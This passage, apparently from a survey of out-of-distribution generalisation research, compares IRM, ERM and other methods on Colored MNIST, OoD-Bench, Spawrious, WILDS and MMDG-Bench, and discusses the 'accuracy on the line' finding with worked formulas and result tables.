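Suppose a network uses only colour and is 85% confident in every answer, which matches its average accuracy over the two training domains. In the 90% domain it is underconfident, so scaling up its output would reduce the loss. In the 80% domain it is overconfident, so scaling up would increase the loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slopes with respect to this scaling are −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A shape-only network that is 75% confident has a slope of zero in both domains, so its penalty is zero. But its loss summed over the two domains is 1.12, against 0.85 for the colour network, so its total is lower only if the penalty weight λ is above about 19. DomainBed draws λ at random between 0.1 and 100,000, so a search with 20 settings will usually include values both above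 and below 19.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the two training domains and averaged ten runs. ERM reached 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. Since colour alone gives 85% on the training domains, ERM must have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM reached 70.8% on the training domains and 66.9% on the test domain. A network that saw only greyscale digits reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM therefore achieved most of the greyscale network's improvement over ERM on the test domain, even though its training did not specify that colour was the unreliable feature.

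### The same success under two selection rules

IRM's accuracy on the training domains was 16.6 points below ERM's, so a rule that rewards such accuracy would reject the better network. Ye and colleagues, who introduced OoD-Bench, list the IRM paper among those that chose models on the test domain. DomainBed's figures show how much depends on this:

| Average accuracy on Colored MNIST (%) | Training-domain validation | Oracle selection |
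|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 67.7 |

IRM leads by half a point under the selection rule that a practitioner could use and by 9.9 points under the oracle. The larger lead comes entirely from the reversed domain, where IRM scores 58.5 against 28.7. A network that had learned nothing would score 50 there, so about 21 points of that 30-point gap could come from not learning colour, and only the remaining 8.5 require some use of shape. The 66.9% in the original experiment is better evidence that IRM can learn to use shape.

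Such a success shows that the IRM penalty can move a network away from a shortcut when the shortcut's strength differs between training domains and researchers choose λ using labelled test data. It doesn't show that anyone could find the right λ without the test data, or that IRM would beat other methods on photographs.

Later work found that small changes to the toy task can undo the result. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used coloured digits with two colours per label. In one version, each label's two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one training domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. This is expected if the two labels share no colours, because each colour then identifies its label in every training domain, so colour meets IRM's condition as well as shape does.

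*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) identifies a problem with IRM's penalty. The practical version checks only linear final layers, so it differs greatly from the full condition. As a result, IRM can generalise worse than ERM even on very simple problems close to the ones that motivated it. This failure is easier to see in a variant of Colored MNIST, where colour is the stable feature and the digit is misleading, than in the original. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues report that IRM's performance can also degrade sharply when the shortcut is very strong.

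### Measuring the two kinds of shift

OoD-Bench puts numbers on diversity shift and correlation shift. As before, p(z) and q(z) are the training and test probabilities of a feature z that does not determine the label. Let S be the set of such features that occur in only one of the two, and T the set that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

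Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either set.

In one Colored MNIST training domain, colour and label agree for 90% of digits, and in the test domain they agree for 10%. Both domains contain only red and green digits, half of each, so diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probabilities of the two labels change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, and the absolute changes add up to 1.6. Correlation shift is therefore ½ × (½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1.6) = 0.8. If every test digit were blue instead, red and green would appear only in the training domain and blue only in the test domain, so diversity shift would be ½ × (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.

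Nobody has a list of the relevant features for photographs, so Ye and colleagues estimate them. They train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the pair came from the training or the test data. The network's internal features serve as z, and a standard density estimate gives p and q. On Colored MNIST with the colour link reversed, the method gave a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0. When the test digits were coloured blue, it gave a correlation shift of 0 and a diversity shift of 0.93. The estimates are somewhat low but identify the right kind of shift. The method's drawback is that it needs labelled test data, which domain generalisation assumes is unavailable.

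Most of the datasets Ye and colleagues measured have almost entirely one kind of shift. PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, have mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO (animals and vehicles in varied settings) and a modified version of the face dataset CelebA have mainly correlation shift. Variants of ImageNet have some of each. Even the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which looks just like the original, has a noticeable correlation shift, and this may partly explain why accuracy fell on it.

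### Which methods beat ERM on each side

Ye and colleagues ran ERM and fifteen other methods on these seven datasets. They used DomainBed's tuning procedure, but mostly with the smaller ResNet-18. On each dataset, a method scores +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's standard error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is within. The first column of figures gives each method's total over the four diversity datasets, and the last gives its total over the three correlation datasets.

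| Method | Diversity score | Colored MNIST (%) | CelebA (%) | NICO (%) | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |
| **ERM** | **0** | **29.9** | **87.2** | **72.1** | **0** |
| IRM | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| Group DRO | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |

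RSC, MMD and SagNet score above ERM under diversity shift and below it under correlation shift. VREx and Group DRO do the reverse, and none of the fifteen methods beats ERM under both. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test every method on both kinds of shift, and that DomainBed's near-ties may come from mixing the two.

The evidence for the second half of that pattern is weak. VREx and Group DRO get their +1 only from Colored MNIST; on CelebA and NICO, both are within ERM's error bar. Group DRO's winning score of 32.5% is also far below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the two photographic datasets with correlation shift, only RSC clearly beats ERM, and only on NICO. RSC is supposed to be a method for diversity shift.

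The scoring also hides the size of wins and losses. MMD earns +1 on PACS for a lead of 0.2 points, because ERM's standard error there rounds to zero, and only −1 on TerraIncognita for a deficit of 4.3. Its average accuracy on the diversity datasets is 69.7, below ERM's 70.5. Of the three winners on that side, only RSC has a higher average than ERM. (With ResNet-50 in DomainBed, RSC was slightly behind ERM on PACS; here it leads by 1.3 points.)

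In these results, the order of methods on Colored MNIST does not help predict their order on either photographic dataset. Across all sixteen methods, counting ties as half, Kendall's τ is −0.10 between Colored MNIST and CelebA and about −0.08 between Colored MNIST and NICO. IRM, first on Colored MNIST by 3.9 points, comes near the bottom on CelebA. But CelebA and NICO hardly agree with each other either, with a τ of about 0.08. Accuracies on CelebA span only three points, with standard errors up to 1.4, so noise would change much of the order even if the true rankings matched. Even so, IRM leads ERM by 30 points on Colored MNIST and trails it by 1.8 points on CelebA, so large gaps on Colored MNIST cannot be treated as a forecast of gaps on other datasets.

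### Spawrious: a realistic shortcut reverses the order again

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to combine shortcuts as controlled as those in Colored MNIST with realistic pictures. They used an image generator to produce about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, and a captioning model to remove pictures without a dog.

In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own main background in training, and all breeds share the beach as a second background. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in the first training domain are in a desert and 3% are on a beach, and in the second domain the split is 87% to 13%. At test time, every breed appears on a background that belonged to a different breed in training, so a classifier that used only the background would get everything wrong. In the many-to-many tasks, bulldogs and dachshunds share one pair of backgrounds,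 labradors and corgis share another, and the two groups swap backgrounds at test time.

This is mainly correlation shift by Ye and colleagues' definition, so their results would suggest using VREx or Group DRO. Lynch and colleagues did not run VREx. Over six tasks, ResNet-18 averaged 63.1% with ERM, 63.5% with Group DRO, 70.8% with CORAL, 71.9% with MMD and 60.6% with IRM, the lowest of the five. CORAL and MMD, which align features between domains, beat ERM by 7.7 and 8.8 percentage points, although each had scored −1 for correlation shift in OoD-Bench.

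These gaps are much larger than DomainBed's, although Lynch and colleagues used DomainBed's code for the methods. The gaps may be slightly inflated because they sorted the tasks into easy, medium and hard by how well ERM did on them. This sorting cannot be the main cause of the larger gaps, since CORAL's largest lead, 11.7 points, is on an easy task.

Spawrious differs from Colored MNIST in two ways that help to explain why the order changed. First, its labels are not deliberately noisy, so the dog itself predicts the breed better than the background does, even in training. ERM scored 72.2% on the easy one-to-one task, where using the background alone would give 0%, so it must have mostly learned the dogs. Second, part of the shortcut in the many-to-many tasks never varies during training. Bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on their own pair of backgrounds in both training domains, so the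 rule "this pair of backgrounds means bulldog or dachshund" satisfies IRM's condition perfectly. On the medium and hard many-to-many tasks, IRM scored 42.4% and 44.5%, below ERM's 51.4% and 47.0%.

So knowing that a problem involves "correlation shift" is not enough to choose a method. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that rankings also differ among benchmarks that all test for shortcuts, with the best methods on one doing poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. This is sensible but can be hard to follow, because Colored MNIST and Spawrious look similar from their descriptions, yet different methods do well on them.

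### Predicting which method will work

In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) try to learn from data which method suits which problem. They assemble a "dataset of datasets" covering many types and combinations of shift, and train a selector to predict which candidate methods do well on each dataset. The selector takes only a dataset's characteristics as input, so it can rank the methods for a new problem without training any of them. Jiang and Teney report that it identified high-performing methods on unseen shifts and datasets, in synthetic, image and language tasks.

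No selector could do this if the differences between methods were all noise. The result is evidence that part of the ranking can be predicted from the data, even though no single ranking holds everywhere. Jiang and Teney call their system a proof of concept, and its recommendations can only be as good as the match between a new problem and the collection it was trained on.

Some shortcuts may be impossible to remove with any method. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, IRM's solution carries over to all domains if there are enough training domains and they differ sufficiently. They could not prove the same for non-linear networks. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (June 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues asked how much data and computation are needed to remove spurious correlations. They split the input into an invariant part, whose relation to the label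 is the same in every domain, and a spurious part, whose relation to the label varies.

They first construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant part from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can, provided that a certain sparse recovery problem is as hard as they assume. Two training domains are enough for the construction. The result is about worst cases, and the difficulty comes from finding the true signal among many irrelevant features, not from the shortcut, which a simple comparison of covariances between domains would expose. This is probably not the main obstacle for image classifiers, which usually find a true signal easily enough.

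The second result concerns the training domains and is easier to apply. Zhou and colleagues define a separation γ, which measures how far the average spurious features differ between domains once the invariant features are fixed. In the simplest case, where domains differ only by a shift μ_e in those averages,

γ = max over pairs of domains e, e′ of ‖μ_e − μ_e′‖_∞,

the largest difference in any single feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which part is invariant. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to 1/(m·γ²), where m is the number of domains. Doubling the number of domains halves the requirement, while doubling their separation cuts it to a quarter.

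Colored MNIST is a rough illustration, though it does not fit the model's Gaussian assumptions. With green coded as −1 and red as +1, its two training domains have a γ of 0.1. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 50% in the other, γ would be 0.4, and by the same scaling a sixteenth of the examples would be enough.

Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating this diversity before attributing a failure to the method. As a proxy, they measure how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between training domains, and take the median over features. Unlike OoD-Bench's measures, this proxy requires no test data. A high value is not sufficient, because the domains must also differ in every spurious direction. The many-to-many tasks in Spawrious don't meet this requirement, because individual backgrounds change between the training domains but the pairing of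 breed groups with background groups changes only at test time.

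## WILDS and MMDG-Bench: the same comparison on field data and on several input types

Most of the datasets described so far either use a shift that researchers already understood, such as recoloured digits, or combine pictures in different styles. A change of hospital or camera alters many things at once, and not all of them are known. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets with shifts of this kind and compares ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on them.

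### How WILDS chose its datasets

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and set three conditions. ERM had to score much lower on the new data than on familiar data. The data split and the score had to reflect a real use. Finally, a method had to have some chance of overcoming the shift, so every training set covers several domains and records each example's domain.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Score |
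|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | name the animal in a photograph (182 classes) | 323 cameras | macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | find tumours in tissue images | 5 hospitals | accuracy |
| RxRx1 | identify the genetic treatment of cells (1,139 classes) | 51 experimental batches | accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | predict 128 laboratory results for a molecule | 120,084 structural families | average precision |
| GlobalWheat | locate wheat heads in field photographs | 47 recording sessions | detection accuracy |
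| CivilComments | detect toxic comments | 16 groups, by identity mentioned and toxicity | accuracy on the worst group |
| FMoW | classify land use in satellite images (62 classes) | 16 years × 5 regions | accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | estimate wealth from satellite images | 23 countries, urban and rural | lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | predict the star rating of a review | thousands of reviewers | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
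| Py150 | complete Python code | 8,421 code repositories | accuracy on class and method names |

DomainBed contains only images and holds out each domain in turn for testing. WILDS fixes one set of test domains and a separate set of validation domains for choosing models. Unlike DomainBed, WILDS also includes what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. In CivilComments, every group of comments occurs in training, but a classifier can still do well on average and badly on a small group. FMoW, PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150 combine subpopulation shift with unseen domains.

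The first condition is hard to check because a low score in a new place may only mean that the place is difficult. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and crowded heads are hard to detect even for a model trained there. Koh and colleagues therefore moved some test-domain data into training where they could, and measured how much the score on the remaining test data rose. On RxRx1, ERM scores 35.9% on familiar batches and 29.9% on new ones. When half the images from the new batches go into training, it scores 39.8% on the other half. The shift therefore lowers the score by 9.9 points, not the 6.0 points that separate familiar batches from new ones.

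This check also ruled some datasets out. On records of New York police stops, models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not help, so the cause was probably noisier data. In a 2021 summary, the Stanford AI Lab reports that the team also left out datasets from autonomous driving and computational biology, because performance did not drop much or other factors explained the drop. Because WILDS keeps only datasets where a change of place or time harms performance, it can't show how often such changes do harm.

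### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of 50 slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 × 96 pixels. The classifier predicts whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour, which is true of half the patches in every split. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches and a fourth supplies 34,904 for validation. The fifth, whose patches look the most distinctive, supplies 85,054 for testing.

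| Accuracy (%) | Training hospitals, new patches | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

Apart from the tie between IRM and CORAL, the methods' order on the test hospital is the reverse of their order on the validation hospital. Much of this is noise. Koh and colleagues trained every method with ten random seeds, and ERM's accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. CORAL led ERM by 1.3 points on the validation hospital, only about one standard error, but trailed it by 10.8 points on the test hospital, more than three standard errors. So CORAL probably does harm there, even with the weakest of the three penalties in the search, and the validation scores did not show it.

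With three seeds, the usual number in WILDS, the standard error of that deficit would have been almost 6 points, so Koh and colleagues ask that Camelyon17 submissions use ten.

Earlier work had found that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Moving a single slide from the test hospital into the training set raised ERM's accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) randomly distorted the training images, including their colours, and ERM rose from 70.8% to 82.0%, almost the same gain, without any data from the test hospital. Knowing what varies helped far more here than any of the three general methods. DomainBed recolours its photographs by default. For Camelyon17, the WILDS leaderboard puts entries that use colour changes or pretraining in a separate track, so that researchers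 can see what a general method contributes.

### iWildCam: new cameras and rare animals

Ecologists want to train a classifier on photographs from existing wildlife cameras and use it on photographs from new cameras. The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 243 cameras for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. About a third of the photographs show no animal. The number of photographs per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

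The score is macro F1. For ocelots, precision P is the share of the classifier's "ocelot" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of ocelots it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, including "empty". If 90 of 100 photographs are empty and 10 show ocelots, a classifier that always answers "empty" has 90% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.95 for "empty" and 0 for ocelots, so its macro F1 is only 0.47. Koh and colleagues chose this score because the rare species are often the ones ecologists most need to monitor.

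| | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Accuracy (%), familiar cameras | Accuracy (%), new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Whether the methods appear to do much worse on new cameras depends largely on the score used. ERM loses 16 points of macro F1 but only 4.1 points of accuracy, and the other three methods lose almost no accuracy. Group DRO has about the same accuracy as ERM, but its macro F1 is 7.1 points lower. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the share of empty photographs differs between cameras and macro F1 averages over whichever species appear in each test set.

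CORAL's lead of 1.8 points over ERM is a little more than two standard errors, but CORAL trails ERM by 0.4 points on the validation cameras. CORAL led ERM by 1.5 points on TerraIncognita, DomainBed's four-camera wildlife dataset, so the small task predicted CORAL's result fairly well. IRM has less than half of ERM's score on iWildCam, which could not have been predicted from TerraIncognita, where all fourteen DomainBed methods finished within about seven points of one another. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual way of estimating IRM's penalty becomes biased when a domain has few examples, which hardly ever happens with four large domains.

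### Three methods against ERM on all ten datasets

The first column of figures gives ERM's score in a familiar setting, and the others give scores on the official test data. PovertyMap's scores are correlations.

| Dataset | ERM, ID | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
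| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM ranks first on eight of the ten datasets. Over the nine datasets with results for all four methods, its average rank is 1.4, against 2.5 for both CORAL and Group DRO and 3.6 for IRM. In DomainBed the order was CORAL, ERM, IRM, Group DRO. Kendall's τ between the two orders is 0.17 if the tie counts as half an agreement. With only four methods this means little, because three in eight random orders would agree at least as well.

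ERM does well here, as it did in DomainBed, but some methods trail it by much more. DomainBed's averages for these four methods were within 2.7 points of one another. On RxRx1, IRM trails ERM by 21.7 points, and on the molecules CORAL trails it by 9.3. Part of the difference may come from tuning. DomainBed's search included penalties weak enough to leave a method close to ERM. Koh and colleagues tuned the shared settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They tried three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM, and used a fixed default for Group DRO.

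CORAL and IRM also drew their training examples equally from every domain, however small. In OGB-MolPCBA the average structural family has fewer than four molecules, so equal sampling changes the mix of molecules the network trains on, whatever the penalty. This probably explains some of the drop in performance there.

All three methods do well on CivilComments because of the same kind of reweighting. ERM is right on 92.2% of comments overall but on only 56.0% of those in the worst group, which is small. Group DRO shifts weight towards such groups and reaches 70.0%. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to their code, which oversamples the small groups, and not to the penalties. In the later experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM with balanced classes reached 66.6%, so plain rebalancing provides about three quarters of Group DRO's gain. The gain is useful, but it doesn't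 measure performance on unseen domains, since Group DRO had examples from every test group.

The better way to select models also differed between DomainBed and WILDS. On DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by selecting models on the training domains than on a held-out domain. Koh and colleagues compared the two methods for ERM on six WILDS datasets and found that selecting on held-out domains worked as well or better. On Camelyon17, it raised test accuracy from 65.8% to 70.3%. One explanation they offer is that most WILDS datasets have many domains of the same kind, while DomainBed's have a few very different ones. Accuracy on images from one new camera probably predicts accuracy on the next camera better than accuracy on cartoons predicts accuracy on sketches.

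These results cover three older methods. By July 2021, according to the Stanford AI Lab, a newer method called Fish led the public leaderboard on several of the datasets. Fish is designed to align the gradients from different domains.

### What unlabelled data added in WILDS 2.0

Hospitals store many slides that no pathologist has annotated, and satellites continuously photograph every region. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. For six of these, their experiments used unlabelled data from the test domains, which made the task domain adaptation.

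CORAL and DANN can use unlabelled data by aligning its features with those of the labelled data. Self-training methods train a network on labels predicted for the unlabelled images. FixMatch does this from the start of training, and teaches the network to give a strongly distorted image the same label it predicted for a mildly distorted copy. Noisy Student finishes training a "teacher" network on the labelled data before using its predictions to train a "student". SwAV learns features from the unlabelled images before any labels are used, by assigning distorted copies of the same image to the same cluster.

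| | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without image distortions | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| ERM | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| ERM with true labels for the added images | – | 58.7 | 44.0 |

The only clear gains were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, SwAV raised the low average and reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 7.4 points to 2.0.

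Sagawa and colleagues also ran the methods on DomainNet, with labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches. All of them except CORAL beat ERM, and FixMatch did especially well. On Camelyon17, however, FixMatch was 11 points below ERM, probably because it trains on its own predictions before they are accurate. Noisy Student, which uses similar distortions but takes its labels from a fully trained teacher, did not have this problem. Because the same team ran both experiments, these results are better evidence than a comparison between two papers that method rankings do not transfer between datasets.

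On iWildCam, the unlabelled photographs came from 3,215 other cameras, not from the test cameras, and no method beat ERM. Training ERM with the true labels for those photographs raised its score from 32.2 to 44.0, so the photographs contained useful information that none of the methods extracted.

Unlabelled data also did not help with wheat, wealth, molecules or text. The successful methods depend on distortions that leave the label unchanged, and these are easy to find only for ordinary photographs. Cropping a picture of a field can remove some of the wheat heads the network should count, and there are no well-tested distortions for molecules. According to the WILDS website, results from the two versions are directly comparable because the labelled data and the scoring stayed the same. But a fair comparison also needs the same distortions, because they add 11 points to the score of ERM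 alone on Camelyon17.

### MMDG-Bench: several inputs at once

A kitchen robot may have a camera and a microphone, and a new kitchen may affect the images and the sound differently. Each kind of input is called a modality. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced MMDG-Bench, which compares ERM with eight methods for combining modalities across domains.

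Two of MMDG-Bench's six datasets test action recognition from video, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. EPIC-Kitchens has eight actions in three kitchens, and HAC has seven actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters. HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of a motor in six states of health, and its domains are the motor's four speeds. The other three test whether a model can tell positive from negative sentiment. Two of these contain English opinion videos from YouTube, and the third contains Chinese clips from films and television.

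Dong and colleagues tried each method's default settings and ten random combinations, chose the best by accuracy on the training domains, and retrained it with two more seeds. They trained 7,402 networks in total. The published search ranges cover only the specialised methods' own settings, with none for ERM, so the search may have slightly favoured the specialised methods.

| Accuracy (%) on hidden domains | EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound | HAC, video and sound | HUST Motor | Sentiment |
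|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 65.6 |
| MOOSA | 63.8 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| CMRF | 63.6 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 66.5 |
| SimMMDG | 63.4 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 64.7 |
| GMP | 62.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 62.4 |
| MBCD | 64.9 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 62.3 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That fits sentiment analysis, where the best method gains 1.0 point, but not the 5.1-point gain on EPIC-Kitchens or the 8.3-point gain on HUST Motor. The 2.0-point gain on HAC is less than two standard errors, although MOOSA and SimMMDG took the top two places with every seed.

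The gains depend on the network, which is a better reason for caution. When Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound networks with newer transformers and reran five of the methods, the largest lead over ERM on EPIC-Kitchens shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7. MOOSA, which had ranked first or second in all four columns of the table, fell below ERM on both action datasets.

The order of the methods carries over better between similar tasks. Across all nine methods, Kendall's τ with the EPIC-Kitchens order is 0.56 for HAC, 0.33 for HUST Motor and 0.17 for sentiment. The HUST Motor figure is low largely because of MBCD, which ranks first on EPIC-Kitchens and last on HUST Motor. Without MBCD, τ between those two tasks is 0.71, so the other eight methods mostly keep their order between kitchen videos and motor vibrations. MBCD hides modalities at random during training and uses a slowly averaged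 copy of the network as teacher, and its failure on motors is hard to predict from that design.

### Corrupted and missing inputs

Dong and colleagues also tested the trained HAC networks with damaged inputs. Adding wind noise to the sound lowered scores by at most 4.2 points. Blurring the video lowered them by between 8.0 and 12.8 points and changed the ranking of the methods. SimMMDG, which ranked second on clean data and first under wind noise, dropped to seventh.

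Removing the sound lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by between 36.5 and 43.9. Without video, ERM fell to 28.5%, about twice the accuracy of guessing among seven actions. Randomly hiding modalities during training raised this only to 32.7%, but it didn't change ERM's accuracy with both inputs.

Which input matters most depends on the task and the shift. When networks trained on English opinion videos were tested on the Chinese clips, removing the text never lowered accuracy and usually raised it, presumably because the text changes most between languages. On HUST Motor, in a test with one training speed, MBCD had the highest accuracy on clean data, at 63.3%. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% without vibration and to 16.2% without sound, which is about what guessing among six states would give.

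MMDG-Bench also includes a small test of OOD detection that treats HAC's actions as familiar and kitchen videos as unfamiliar. SimMMDG had the best average AUROC at 0.62, against 0.57 for ERM. When cartoons were the hidden domain, every method scored below 0.5, so the networks tended to rate the kitchen videos as more familiar than cartoon versions of actions they had learned. As with the sketched horse, a detector that reacts to style rejects inputs that the classifier should handle.

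### What makes these tasks harder

Field datasets differ from DomainBed's in several ways at once, so comparing suites cannot show which difference matters. Comparisons within one dataset are more useful.

The number of classes explains low scores better than it explains how much a shift lowers them. Camelyon17 has two classes and RxRx1 has 1,139, yet ERM's score on both is about a quarter lower after the shift than in the familiar setting. Rare classes are a separate difficulty. On iWildCam they account for most of the contrast between accuracy and macro F1, and giving every species equal weight in training lowered ERM's macro F1 from 31.0 to 26.2. A class can also be hard without being rare. On HAC's cartoons, no method recognised more than about a quarter of the drinking scenes, which Dong and colleagues attribute to drinking's similarity to eating.

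ERM does better when it is trained on more domains. On EPIC-Kitchens, training on two kitchens instead of one raises ERM's score by 8.5 points, more than the 5.1 that the best method adds. On HUST Motor, going from one speed to three adds 27.3 points, compared with 8.3 from the best method. The extra domains also bring extra data, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Having many small domains can hurt the specialised methods, as IRM's result on iWildCam suggests.

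Shifts can also compound. On FMoW, accuracy is similar across regions when the test images come from the same years as the training images, and a gap between regions appears only on later images. Testing region alone or time alone would have missed the worst of the problem.

New input types are difficult partly because the methods' tools were made for photographs, as the failures on molecules and text in WILDS 2.0 show. The signal itself can also be a cause. Dong and colleagues checked whether sound did badly on HAC only because its network was weak, and found that a much stronger sound network still reached only 28.5% on its own, against 66.8% for video.

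## Accuracy on the line: do the benchmarks contain the failure they are meant to test?

If classifiers often relied on shortcuts that break in new domains, the ones with the highest ID accuracy should often have low OOD accuracy, because they would have exploited the shortcuts most fully. Colored MNIST has this pattern, but on most other datasets researchers have found the opposite.

### Thousands of models on a line

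Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They tested each model on held-out images from its training source and on images from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. Before plotting, they rescaled both with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so differences near 100% count for more. On these axes the models lie close to a straight line:

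Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Suppose a is 0.7 and b is 0. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a rescaled value of 0.84. The line maps this to 0.59, which corresponds to 72.2% OOD accuracy. At 90% ID accuracy the prediction is 81.5%, and at 99% it is 94.8%. Every model loses accuracy on the new data, but their order stays the same.

The R² values below give the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line explains.

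| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | the test set with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
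| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 moved it along the same line. For such shifts, if two models clearly differ in accuracy on familiar data, that difference is enough to predict which will do better on new data.

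Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. There are two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves μ by a distance β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

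|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever the classifier uses. The random part of the shift therefore has little effect, leaving a line with slope α/γ. (The numerical example above corresponds to α = 0.7 and γ = 1.) This explanation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the features that classifiers rely on. A reversed shortcut violates that assumption because it changes those features.

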